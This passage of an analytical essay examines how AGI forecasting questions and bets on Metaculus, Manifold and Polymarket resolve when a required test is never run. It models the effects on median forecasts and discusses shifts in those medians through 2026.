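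Creators can therefore resolve a question more or less as they like when its test was never run. In the comments on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader predicted that nobody would bother to exclude SAT questions from a training run "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". Another replied that the market's creator had already said he would rely on expert consensus instead of the strict criteria. The market could then resolve without the test, but anyone who had bet on the strict criteria now held a bet on expert opinion. The creator of another market, Manifold's *AGI When?*, warned traders from the start that its criteria were a draft and could change to fit the spirit of the question.

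The Manifold mirror of the general question could cause a separate dispute, because it is supposed to use "the same criteria" as Metaculus but still displays the 75% minimum. If the Metaculus question resolved on a model that fell below that minimum in one subject, the mirror's creator would have to choose between following Metaculus and following the text shown to traders. Either choice would be defensible, so the moderators would probably not overrule it.

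On Polymarket, a trader proposes an outcome and anyone can dispute it. Disputes go to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* says voters start with the written criteria but also consider the "spirit of the market", meaning what a reasonable participant would have understood when it opened. For example, a market on whether Elon Musk would leave DOGE, a US government cost-cutting body, went ahead even though someone could argue that he had never formally joined. An earlier market had already resolved that he had joined.

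Voters don't apply this approach consistently. A market on the 2025 Detroit Grand Prix named IndyCar, the racing series, as its primary source, but also accepted "a consensus of credible reporting". After the press agreed on a winner, somebody proposed that result. Another trader disputed it, and the voters sided with that trader, insisting on official confirmation from IndyCar. A market on the Democratic nomination for mayor of New York had a similar clause, but there press reports were enough and nobody objected.

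The voters had a reason for caution about the Detroit race, since officials sometimes change a result after review. But they enforced a requirement that the text had expressly relaxed. Polymarket Guide considers this a mistake and argues that voters should honor such a clause whatever the subject. The same could happen to an AGI question that accepts a "sufficiently similar" test, since a clause allowing substitutes helps only if the people deciding are willing to use it.

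Who decides also matters. According to Polymarket Guide, a small group of UMA community members had disproportionate influence over outcomes until July 2025, when Polymarket publicly called for a more open process. A committee of three is even smaller, but forecasters at least know the rule for choosing its members.

### Should they follow the text or the intent?

Metaculus tends to resolve questions according to their wording. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. Keeping to a reasonable reading of the words makes this less likely. It also makes the forecast more informative, since everyone is predicting the same thing.

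The argument for following a question's intent is that it serves the people who use the forecasts. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a post on LessWrong, observes that forecasters usually want clear rules, while readers want an answer to the question the author had in mind. It gives the example of a question meant to predict how many people caught COVID-19 in early 2020, which could end up predicting how fast governments deployed tests. The AGI questions have the same weakness, because their answers depend partly on when somebody organizes a test.

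The post compares this choice with one in accounting. Detailed rules are predictable and useful when people don't trust whoever applies them, but each new situation creates a loophole. Broad principles work better in unexpected situations but leave more room for favoritism. The post's author would have preferred Metaculus to ask whether Congress would pass "a bill such as" a particular gun-control bill, rather than that exact bill, because the same measure might pass under another number. He accepted that his wording would be harder to resolve.

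A commenter replied that uncertainty about how a question will resolve does more harm than an occasional wrong answer. The commenter had become much less comfortable using Polymarket after it changed, in the commenter's view, the criteria of a market on the US election. The author then set out a compromise:

1. if the wording is ambiguous, intent should decide between the possible readings;
2. if the wording is clear, intent shouldn't change the result.

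The commenter wasn't satisfied, because people disagree about which wording is clear. Another forecaster had been confused by a question that the commenter and its author both found unambiguous.

*Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules* puts more of this risk on traders. Zvi promises to fix a mismatch between a question's text and its spirit as soon as somebody points it out, but anyone who bets on an ambiguity that nobody has raised does so at their own risk. If a case is still ambiguous at the end, he goes by the spirit of the question and what traders could reasonably have expected. People who know his judgment may be happy to rely on it, but that is a lot to expect of about 1,800 forecasters on a question that could stay open until 2200.

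*Types of specification problems in forecasting* distinguishes ambiguous questions from *misaligned* ones, whose text may be clear but doesn't cover what the person asking cares about. A missing test exposes both faults. "Sufficiently similar" is ambiguous, so administrators can reasonably use the purpose of the test to decide which substitutes are close enough. The requirement for one system to meet all four criteria is clear. If that requirement makes the question a poor measure of AGI, the question is misaligned, but administrators still can't ignore the requirement under the compromise.

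People who appeal to intent also have to show what the intent was. Metaculus normally decides by the resolution criteria alone, but it allows that the background to an older question may help to interpret those criteria. The 2020 version of the introduction to the weakly general question asked when AGI would be "first developed and demonstrated", which makes it difficult to argue that the author never cared whether anyone demonstrated the result. It also explained that the author wanted a definition tied more closely to "established benchmarks", which supports accepting tests that researchers actually run in place of one they have abandoned.

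## When does a missing test lead to No, to annulment or to an open question?

If nobody runs a required test, administrators who follow the question's text can resolve it as No, annul it without scoring anyone, or leave it open. Their choice depends mostly on the question's wording, so two questions about the same machine can end differently.

### Ambiguous and Annulled

Metaculus resolves a question as *Ambiguous* when it is unclear what happened, for example because news reports conflict or nobody published the information. It resolves a question as *Annulled* when what happened is clear but the question itself is unclear, usually because its author overlooked a possibility or assumed something that turned out to be false. In either case, forecasters get no score and Metaculus drops the question from any competition.

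Until April 2023, Metaculus used Ambiguous for questions it would now label either Ambiguous or Annulled. It separated the two labels to show why a question had failed. When a test is missing, the right label depends on what the question is about. Ambiguous fits if the question is whether a machine *could* pass and there is little evidence either way. Annulled fits better if the question is who won a contest that the organizers canceled, because what happened is clear. Today administrators could reasonably annul the Loebner silver-medal question. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because Metaculus still lists the loss of an expected data source under Ambiguous.

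Metaculus also warns question writers about questions that have no clear way to resolve as No. Suppose someone asks whether any existing system could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. One success would settle the question as Yes, but failures by public models wouldn't settle it as No, because a company might have a better model it hasn't released. The only realistic outcomes are Yes and Annulled, which biases the question.

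Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A* shows how a market's creator could exploit annulment. The creator of a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas bets heavily on YES and collects the winnings if they do. If they don't, the creator starts an argument about what "aliens" meant and resolves the market as N/A, which reverses every trade and returns the stake.

A question may lean toward No, for instance by requiring a lot of proof for Yes, as long as there is a clear way to reach either answer. The two AGI questions meet this condition, though reaching an answer could take a very long time. A date question can resolve as later than its range, as one did when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster hadn't flown by 29 March 2022, the last date in that question's range. The range of Anthony's weakly general question ends in January 2200. In a copy of the question from when it had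 1,523 forecasters, they gave a later date a 2% probability.

### One machine, five questions

Suppose that by the end of 2029 one system could pass all four tests in the general AI question. Outsiders have published its scores on MMLU and APPS, and a robot under its control has built the model Ferrari. But nobody has held the two-hour Turing test, the developer has made no statement, and the question's committee has never met.

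| Question | Deciding clause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will an AI pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test before 2030? | "pass", with a deadline | No |
| When will a certain prize, since discontinued, award its medal for passing a Turing test? | The medal must come from that prize | Ambiguous or Annulled |
| When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced? | Demonstration, developer statement or committee vote, with a closing date in December 2199 | Still open |
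| Will a system capable of passing the test exist before 2030? | "capable of" | Yes, if other evidence convinces whoever resolves it |
| Will an AI pass the test before 2030? If nobody tries, the question resolves to its author's estimate that one could. | The written fallback | A percentage, such as 80% |

The first result has occurred in practice. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, reviewed 259 questions and found that missing attempts sometimes surprised forecasters. In one case, performance on a task improved less than they expected, apparently because nobody had tried. In another, someone had met the technical specifications but hadn't submitted the result to a journal, as the question required.

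To resolve a question as No, administrators also have to be satisfied that the event didn't happen. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that a lack of reports is good evidence of this when the event would have been big news, but poor evidence when the event is obscure. A public pass in a two-hour Turing test would probably make the news, while a score on an old programming benchmark could go unnoticed in an appendix.

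Administrators could in theory annul the general question on the grounds that its author assumed somebody would hold the Turing test, but that assumption hasn't failed while the question is open, since a university could hold the test next year. The assumption has failed if a question depends on a prize that has closed for good.

A question worded in terms of capability may still require someone to run the test. Manifold's market *AGI When?* resolves to the year when a system exists that is "capable of passing" a high-quality Turing test, which on its face doesn't require anyone to hold one. Yet one trader sold their shares after concluding from earlier comments that somebody would have to bother "to make the test". According to another trader, the market resolves to 2049 if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2048. If the creator insisted on a real test, a capable system still untested by then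 would lead to the same result as no system at all.

The fallback in the last row also has a real precedent. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community* asked whether an AI would beat the site's combined forecast before 2026. If none did, and no negative result came out in the last quarter of 2025, the creator would resolve the market to their own probability that an existing system could have done it with four months of one engineer's time. Under this rule, a missing test doesn't count as a failure, but traders depend on the creator's opinion.

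### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set the terms of a real bet with a similar problem in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*. Marcus is a scientist known for his skepticism about generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024 they agreed that Brundage would win if AI systems could perform eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The loser would give money to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus lost and $20,000 if Brundage lost.

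Seven of the tasks are:

- follow a new film and answer questions about it;
- do the same for a new novel;
- write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

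The other three are to produce Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help. Brundage needs at least one of these to win. The word "caliber" means no prize committee has to act, much as the weakly general question requires only a test "of the type" that would win a medal.

The terms don't name anyone to organize the tasks. Only the task on proofs has anything like a test protocol, added after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The system would have to correctly convert all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics, and the terms leave one limit for this test to be announced. The two men must together choose a panel of judges, which decides everything else. The judges have broad discretion, can consult anyone they like and may take months.

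Under the terms, the judges must decide whether each task was technically feasible by the deadline with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They must not rule out success on a task "simply because no system happens to have addressed" it. So if nobody tries to have an AI write a Pulitzer-caliber book, Brundage doesn't automatically lose that task. The judges could also test a 2027 system in early 2028 if its developer still offered it, but a question that requires a pass before the deadline wouldn't count that result.

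In practice, missing tests still favor Marcus. The judges must find eight tasks feasible for Brundage to win, so Marcus only needs them to remain unconvinced about three. The odds add to Brundage's disadvantage because he risks $20,000 to gain $2,000, so he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Even if he were certain that AI could do eight of the tasks, he would lose money on average if there were a 10% chance of the judges refusing to credit an untested one.

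Brundage therefore has the stronger reason to organize the tests, but little money at stake. Both men have pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, so the bet decides only who directs $22,000 to charity. Testing eight tasks at the full cost limit would require $8 million of computing. Some tasks would cost far less to test, since a few people could show a model a new film and question it in an afternoon, but nobody can test a claimed Nobel-caliber discovery that way.

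Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* could fail if the two men couldn't agree on judges, because the terms provide no other way to choose a panel. The bet would then have no winner, and administrators could reasonably annul the question. In a copy from January 2025, the 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that forecast is of little use now because it predates nearly two years of AI progress.

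Marcus still treats the criteria as a serious standard. According to the AGI Society, he cited them in September 2026 when responding to Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. They restrict combining systems less than the Metaculus questions do, because they exclude only "10 completely separate systems" and allow some tailoring to each task. If OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof holds up and the judges consider it important enough, Brundage could therefore offer it as evidence for the discovery task, even though it didn't come from Astra.

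An earlier bet by two skeptics had no feasibility clause. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the question on long Turing tests, and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of seven events would occur by 1 January 2026. Two of the events were a score above 80% on every MMLU task and a score above 80% on the hardest APPS problems. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the skeptics expected to lose unless something weird happened, "like people stop publishing on all the benchmarks". Without a feasibility clause, an unpublished score would have helped the skeptics even if every leading model could have earned it.

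### What date does a late ruling give?

A late ruling on either AGI question can be backdated to the date the qualifying system "and its capabilities" were first publicly described. The text is unclear on whether that includes capabilities nobody had tested.

In the earlier example, a laboratory reports on its model in June 2027, and the model passes the last test, a university's two-hour Turing test, in February 2029. There are at least three ways to date that result:

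| Reading of "its capabilities" | Resolution date |
|---|---|
| A general account of the system is enough | June 2027 |
| Someone must have described each required ability, with or without proof | June 2027 if the report claimed all four, otherwise up to February 2029 |
| Someone must have reported each test result | February 2029 |

The second reading fits the text best. The first makes the words "and its capabilities" nearly redundant, and the third is hard to reconcile with the text, which allows a talk or a press release and leaves the judgment for later. Under the second reading, an untested ability counts as described if the laboratory claimed it, but not if nobody had mentioned it. A sentence in the 2027 report claiming that the model could pass for human in a long conversation might then move the resolution date by 20 months, without anyone running a test.

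If nobody had publicly described a system's conversational ability before the committee ruled in its favor, the committee's published decision could be the first description. The resolution date would then be the date of the vote.

Backdating also depends on which model takes the test. In 2029 the university would probably test a current model, whose description might be only weeks old. The 2027 model might have passed too, but its developer may have withdrawn it by then, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Administrators could infer that the older model qualified, but only from proxy evidence again. Without that inference, the date would still be late despite the dating rule.

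### Questions that depend on other questions

If an AGI question stays open, related questions can be delayed too. Manifold's copy of the general question resolves by the same criteria, so the same missing test delays it. But it closes in 2100, about a century before the original, and its creator might have to extend it or settle it while the Metaculus question was still open. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* resolves only after the Metaculus question does. It doesn't close until the year 3000, so a long delay is manageable, but an annulment would be a problem. The creator promised to judge whether the AI that caused the Metaculus question to resolve was really general, and after an annulment there would be no such AI to judge.

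Questions about the time from weak AGI to superintelligence need a starting date. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is about the first superintelligent AI. It closes in 2150 and is scheduled to resolve in 2200. It could reach that date without a starting date if it relies on the weakly general question and that question is still open. Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) is about a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions. It is scheduled to resolve a hundred years later, in 2300.

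Even when a starting date exists, any error in it changes the measured gap by the same amount. If superintelligent AI appeared in December 2029, the gap would be 30 months from a weak AGI dated June 2027 but only 10 months from one dated February 2029. In October 2025 the median forecast on casens's question about the first superintelligent AI was 32.6 months, so how the dating rule is read could affect the result as much as the pace of AI research. Superintelligence might even arrive while the weakly general question was still open because nobody had run the *Montezuma's Revenge* test under the required conditions.

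Some dependent questions include a fallback that doesn't cover a test that is never held. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* resolves to the model that passes the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, "or an equivalent test if Longbets no longer exists". If Long Bets still exists but nobody holds the test, that clause doesn't apply. The market then has to rely on its last provision, which lets moderators agree on an answer or cancel the market if the outcome is ambiguous.

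The effect is less obvious in Metaculus' paired conditional questions, which ask how likely something is if another event happens and if it doesn't. Suppose one pair asks whether unemployment will exceed 10% in 2031, depending on whether an AI passes a Turing test before 2030. If nobody holds the test, the Turing test question resolves as No. Metaculus then annuls the forecast that assumed a pass and scores the one that assumed no pass. People who entered a low number for the second forecast because they imagined weaker AI would be scored on a world with very capable but untested AI.

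### How often do questions fail?

Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%, but don't give the period or a separate rate for questions about AI. Metaculus had no Annulled resolution before April 2023, so the historical rate presumably includes questions resolved as Ambiguous. They compare this rate with that of questions written by AI agents in September and October 2025. An expert checked 100 of these and found that three should be annulled, from which they estimate a rate of 3.9%. The plausible range is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the sample is too small to show that the AI-written questions need annulment less often.

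In all three cases, the data needed to settle the question were unavailable, which is similar to a missing test. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources didn't publish the required figures for the other two. The annulment rate also depends on who resolves the questions. The automated system annulled only five of all 1,499, and it missed two of the three in the expert's sample.

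Those machine-written questions were due to resolve within about three months. When an AGI question can stay open for 180 years, there is far more time for a prize, benchmark or organizer to disappear, so neither percentage is a good estimate of the question's risk.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) provides the best figure specific to AI. Of 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, so the failure rate at that point was at most 38%. The true rate was probably much lower, because some questions looked more than six years ahead and would still have been open.

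Some questions are never marked Ambiguous or Annulled but still don't get an answer. After Dillon published his review, someone who had written many unresolved AI questions told Dillon he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but he hadn't done so eighteen months later. A count of Ambiguous and Annulled outcomes would leave those questions out, so it understates how often AI questions go unanswered.

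## How does a missing test change the forecasts, and how should they be read?

A forecaster on either AGI question has to estimate when a machine will be good enough, and then how long it will take someone to show this in a way the rules accept. Metaculus publishes only the combined date. A short calculation shows how much the second estimate can affect that date.

### Waiting for someone to run the test

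Suppose a capable system already exists, and people run qualifying tests at random times, at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance that nobody runs one in the next *t* years is exp(−*rt*), so the chance of a demonstration within *t* years is 1 − exp(−*rt*). This chance reaches one half at *t* = ln 2 / *r*, which is the median wait in years.

| Tests per year (*r*) | Median wait | Chance of a demonstration within three years |
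|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 26% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 78% |
| 1 | 8 months | 95% |

If tests are run once every five years on average, someone who is certain that a capable system exists should still give only a 45% chance of "yes" to a question that requires a demonstration within three years.

Both AGI questions also accept a developer statement, and the general question accepts a committee vote. If these routes to resolution are independent, their rates add. With tests at 0.2 a year and each of the other two routes at 0.1, the total is 0.4 a year and the median wait falls to 1.7 years. Failed tests lengthen the wait. Under the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, a machine that nobody can tell from a human passes a single trial only 56% of the time, so 0.2 single-trial tests a year would produce about 0.11 passes a year, and the median wait for a pass would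 be 6.2 years.

Nobody knows what *r* is. Two years without a long Turing test, as 2025 and 2026 appear to have been, would have a 67% chance at a rate of 0.2 but only a 14% chance at a rate of 1. That favors the lower rate by about five to one. Those two years may be a poor guide to the future, though, because people would have much more reason to hold the test once a system had clearly met the other three items.

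If no capable system exists yet, the forecaster has two waits to combine. Let *c* be the yearly rate at which a capable system arrives. The chance that both events have happened within *t* years is

1 − (*c* exp(−*rt*) − *r* exp(−*ct*)) / (*c* − *r*).

A forecaster might give a median of two years until a capable system exists, and expect tests at a rate of 0.2 a year after that. The median time until the system is tested is then 6.5 years, not the 5.5 years given by adding the median waits for the system and the test. The medians don't add because each wait can be very long but can't be shorter than zero.

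### What a backdated ruling does to the wait

All of this assumes that the question resolves to the date of the demonstration. Under the dating rule in the AGI questions, a late ruling can instead use the date when the system and its capabilities were first publicly described. If forecasters could rely on that, they would leave the wait for a test out of their forecasts, and the median would be close to the capability date.

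Forecasters can't fully rely on backdating, since the tester may use a newer model or administrators may read the rule differently. Suppose a laboratory releases and fully describes a capable system on 1 January 2027, and tests occur at an average rate of 0.2 a year. A forecaster's median date then depends on how likely they think backdating is.

| Chance that administrators backdate the ruling | Median forecast |
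|---|---|
| 0% | June 2030 |
| 30% | September 2028 |
| 50% or more | January 2027 |

A forecaster who goes from 30% to 50% on a point of interpretation gets a median 20 months earlier, even if their beliefs about AI stay the same.

Backdating helps only if a ruling eventually comes. At a constant rate of 0.2 tests a year, a ruling would almost certainly come before 2200. But people lose interest in old tests. If the rate started at 0.2 and fell by 10% a year, the expected number of tests over all time would be only two, and the chance of none would be 14%. Forecasters have given this possibility little weight. They put 1.5% of their probability beyond 2200 in a copy of Anthony's weakly general question from July 2025, and 2.3% six weeks later.

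### How annulment changes the best forecast

Annulment works differently because it removes the score. Let *p* be the probability that the true answer to a yes-or-no question is Yes. Let *a* be the chance that administrators resolve the question if the answer is Yes, and *b* the chance that they do so if it is No. In all other cases they annul it. A forecaster who enters *x* then has an expected score, under the logarithmic rule, of

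*pa* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) *b* ln(1 − *x*).

The value of *x* that maximizes this is

*x* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*) *b*),

which is the probability of Yes given that somebody scores the question. With *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, the best forecast is 88%. If *b* is zero, so that administrators never resolve the question as No, the best forecast is 100% for anyone who thinks Yes is possible at all.

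The best forecast, expressed as odds, is the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*, so only the ratio matters. When *a* and *b* are equal, the forecaster should enter *p*, however high the annulment rate is. Missing tests tend to make the ratio large, because one pass can prove that a capable system exists, but no number of failures can prove that none does.

The forecast would be much lower on a question that treats a missing test as No. If *p* is still 60% and there is a 50% chance that someone tests a capable system in time, the best forecast on that question is 30%. The same belief about machines gives 88% under the other rule.

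For date questions, the forecaster should weight each date by the chance that the question will be scored if the event happens then. The five people who answered Metaculus' question on the Loebner silver medal apparently assumed that the contest would continue. If they expected the question to be annulled unless the contest returned, this seemingly naive assumption was the right way to maximize their scores, because they could only earn points if someone was awarding medals.

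Something similar can happen on the AGI questions without any annulment. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that nobody will settle the question in the forecaster's lifetime, and a 60% chance that it will resolve after a wait with a median of 3.5 years. Their honest median is nine years away, but if they care only about points they will live to receive, they will enter 3.5 years. So a missing test can make a published date later by delaying resolution, or earlier by giving forecasters a reason to ignore the chance that the question won't resolve in their lifetime.

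### What happened to the two medians

The median forecast for weakly general AI fell for years. It was 2036 in February 2021, according to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. When someone opened the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median was 18 October 2025. That date passed without a resolution, and since July 2025 the median has moved in both directions.

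| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | Months ahead | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 | – | Anthony |
| 9 August 2025 | – | – | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 | – | Anthony |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| 26 February 2026 | – | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | – | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
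| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, while AI was improving quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, he had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

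Forecasters thus underestimated AI on benchmarks that somebody runs, while their dates for the weakly general question kept moving later. The October 2025 median could still look fairly accurate if administrators someday rule that a model described before 18 October 2025 had met the criteria, because the question would then resolve to a date before that day.

### Why did the weakly general median move later?

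Testing delay is one possible explanation. If the chance of a test being run is the same each month, the median stays the same distance ahead however long forecasters have already waited. From October 2025 to July 2026 it stayed 24 or 25 months ahead, as one would expect if forecasters believed that a capable system existed and were waiting for someone to test it. The general median did not move forward in the same way, which also fits, since forecasters who think no system can yet build the model Ferrari must first wait for one that can.

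The explanation fits the quartiles less well. In June 2026 the median was 24 months away, so a constant rate would put the lower and upper quartiles about 10 and 48 months away. They were actually 5 and 69 months away. Strong disagreement among forecasters about the rate could produce this pattern, but so could disagreement about AI. The explanation also requires forecasters to ignore backdating, because anyone who expected a ruling to reach back to an existing model would have put the date in the past.

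A stricter reading of the criteria could have had the same effect. Someone who had assumed that a good chatbot would be enough would enter a later date after learning that one system must also explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Ethan Mollick's posts in February and March 2026, which named the Atari game as the only unmet item, may have made some people notice this requirement, though there is no direct evidence that they did. Metaculus also appears to have dropped the limit on SAT exams after March 2023, which should have led careful readers to forecast an earlier date.

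New forecasters can explain very little of the shift. Anthony's question had 1,674 forecasters at the end of August 2025, and Metaculus listed 1.7k the following June. Allowing for rounding, at most 75 people had joined, less than 5% of the total. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so 75 newcomers with late dates would have had some influence, but not enough to cause the shift unless existing forecasters also updated.

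The remaining explanation is that the Metaculus users changed their views of AI. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, charts how well-known forecasters revised their dates. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later, as did the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Only Todd, of those on the chart, moved his earlier. The Metaculus users moved in the same direction as nearly everyone whose change is described here, so their change needs no special explanation.

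The forecasts diverged in 2026. Everyone on the chart who updated between January and April moved to an earlier date, while the weakly general median was about eight months later in June than it had been in October 2025. A testing delay or a stricter reading of the question is a more plausible explanation for this period than for any other. Another possible explanation is that some forecasters rarely checked the question, and their forecasts in spring 2026 still reflected the pessimism of late 2025.

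Between late July and late October 2026, the weakly general median moved almost a year earlier and the general median about two years. In those three months OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Joey Krug published his video of it playing *Montezuma's Revenge*. A good attempt at the missing Atari test should bring the weakly general date forward even if nobody's view of AI has changed. The general question doesn't include the game, so most of its two-year shift probably reflects a changed view of AI. But the expected wait shrank by about 60% for the weakly general question and 35% for the general one, and the video may account for part of that difference.

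Forecasters' comments and votes give limited help in choosing between these explanations. Metaculus lets users vote on "key factors" that might affect a forecast. In October 2025 the five leading factors on Anthony's question included a war over Taiwan, limits on electricity and chips, and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, and none concerned a test. This suggests that people were thinking about AI progress rather than who would organize a Turing test, but the votes are a poor measure of serious opinion. The Vienna entry had 22 votes, while electricity and chips had none. On the general question, according to Longterm Wiki, 16 votes went to a factor under which a collapse in funding for AI companies would make AGI arrive *earlier*. The 682 comments on the weakly general question may contain better evidence.

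Changed views of AI are the best-supported explanation for the changes in the forecasts in 2025 and for the general question's shift since July 2026. The explanation for the first half of 2026 is still unclear.

### Metaculus and Manifold on the same wager

Forecasts on the Kurzweil–Kapor wager are easier to compare because two platforms have questions about the same test with the same deadline. On 30 October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question put the chance that an AI would pass before 2030 at 85%. Five days later, traders on Manifold, who use play money, put it at 52%. A second Manifold market, with the same title as Barnett's question, stood at 55%.

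The gap persisted. Metaculus was at the same 85% on Barnett's question in August 2025, while a copy of Manifold from April 2025 showed 58%. The main Manifold market was at 54% with 985 traders in June 2026, according to Accrue's *Markets by Daniel Reeves*, which lists markets by that market's creator.

Differences in the resolution rules probably explain very little of the gap. If nobody holds the test, Kapor wins, so both platforms should resolve their questions as No. The most likely exception is that Kapor concedes without a test. The Long Now Foundation could then announce that Kurzweil has won, which would resolve one Manifold market as Yes. Barnett's question might not count a concession, because it asks whether an AI will "complete the Turing Test". But this difference would make Manifold's figure higher than Metaculus's, and Manifold's is much lower.

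Annulment is an equally weak explanation. Administrators would have to be about five times as likely to resolve the question when the true answer is Yes as when it is No for a true probability of 52% to become a best forecast of 85%. The wager has a winner by default, so administrators would have little reason to annul a No.

The two groups may instead disagree about whether the test will take place. Suppose both thought an AI would have a 90% chance of passing if the test were held. Metaculus' 85% would then imply a 94% chance that the test goes ahead, and Manifold's 52% would imply only 58%. Some Manifold traders doubted that anyone was planning tests. But the trader who was sure that nobody would train a model to lie well enough also thought Long Bets was committed to a test in 2029, so that trader doubted that an AI would pass, not that the test would be held.

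Old forecasts could also account for some of the gap. Between 25 August and 30 October 2025, the number of forecasters on Barnett's question stayed at 524 or 525 and the number of comments at 111, so the 85% may largely reflect what people thought years earlier. Manifold's traders seem to have thought their own price on the wager could rise close to Metaculus' figure. In November 2025 they gave a 56% chance that it would exceed 80% at some point before the end of 2026.

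Comparing two Metaculus questions tells us more about the effect of a missing organizer. On the same October day, the median for Metaculus' question on a long, informed, adversarial Turing test was 10 May 2029, and a quarter of the probability lay after October 2033. Forecasters therefore gave a pass before 2030 a probability somewhat above 50% and well below 75%, compared with 85% for the wager. The tests are similar in length but differ in judges and pass mark, and only the wager has a committee, a deadline and a supporting foundation. If having an organizer explained the whole difference, it would add between 10 and 35 percentage points to the forecast. But only 175 people had answered the question without an organizer, compared with 525 for the wager, so the difference may partly reflect who answered.

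Manifold's *AGI When?* shows why readers shouldn't read too much into a number of this kind. The question requires only a capable system, so testing delay should matter less, yet its headline "expected" year was 2031 in a copy from April 2025, 2036 in one from March 2026 and 2046 in one from May 2026. The figure is a mean, and the last option, 2049, also covers all later years.

The 2046 figure is not a credible estimate of when a machine will be able to pass, because it can't be reconciled with the wager market. If there was a 54% chance that an AI would pass the wager's test by 2029, there was at least a 54% chance that a capable system would exist by then. Even if all the remaining probability were on 2049, the mean would be no later than 2038. Traders may have decided that the capability market would not resolve without a real test, or a few large trades may have distorted it.

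### Do forecasters answer the criteria or the headline?

News reports often leave out the criteria. The Decoder turned a median for the weakly general question into a headline about "human-like AI by 2026". TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reported the forecast for the general question as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Specialists do this too. FutureSearch included Metaculus in a chart of when "most cognitive labor will be fully automated", although neither AGI question asks about jobs. The chart's author admitted that the shared definition was "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters.

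People dispute whether the forecasters make the same mistake. Critics argue that the median dates have been too early to come from people who had read the tests. In May 2023 the forecast gave a 25% chance of a qualifying system by July 2024. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* called it hard to imagine how a program could fool Loebner judges by then. A commenter replied that AI might first automate AI research and then quickly reach the silver-medal standard, but the author found that even harder to imagine by July 2024. Critics also note that ordinary chatbots refuse some requests, so even a very capable model could fail if a judge asked for something forbidden.

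The other side can answer that the scoring rule rewards people for reading the question text, and that some clearly do. One Manifold trader, for example, bet against "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 because of the Atari item. Forecasters also distinguish between the two Metaculus questions, whose medians were more than five years apart in October 2025. That gap is weaker evidence of reading the text than it seems, because someone who read only the titles would also expect "weakly general" AI to come first.

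The strongest evidence that forecasters answered the headline rather than the criteria is the contrast between the AGI questions and the benchmark forecasts in Todd's review. If people had been forecasting the four tests, their errors should have resembled those on other tests, where they mostly expected progress to be slower than it was. But a question that requires passing several tests depends on the last one to be passed, so forecasters could have been too pessimistic about the mathematics and still much too optimistic about Atari games and Turing tests. We can't tell from the available figures whether forecasters ignored the criteria or read them and misjudged the hardest part.

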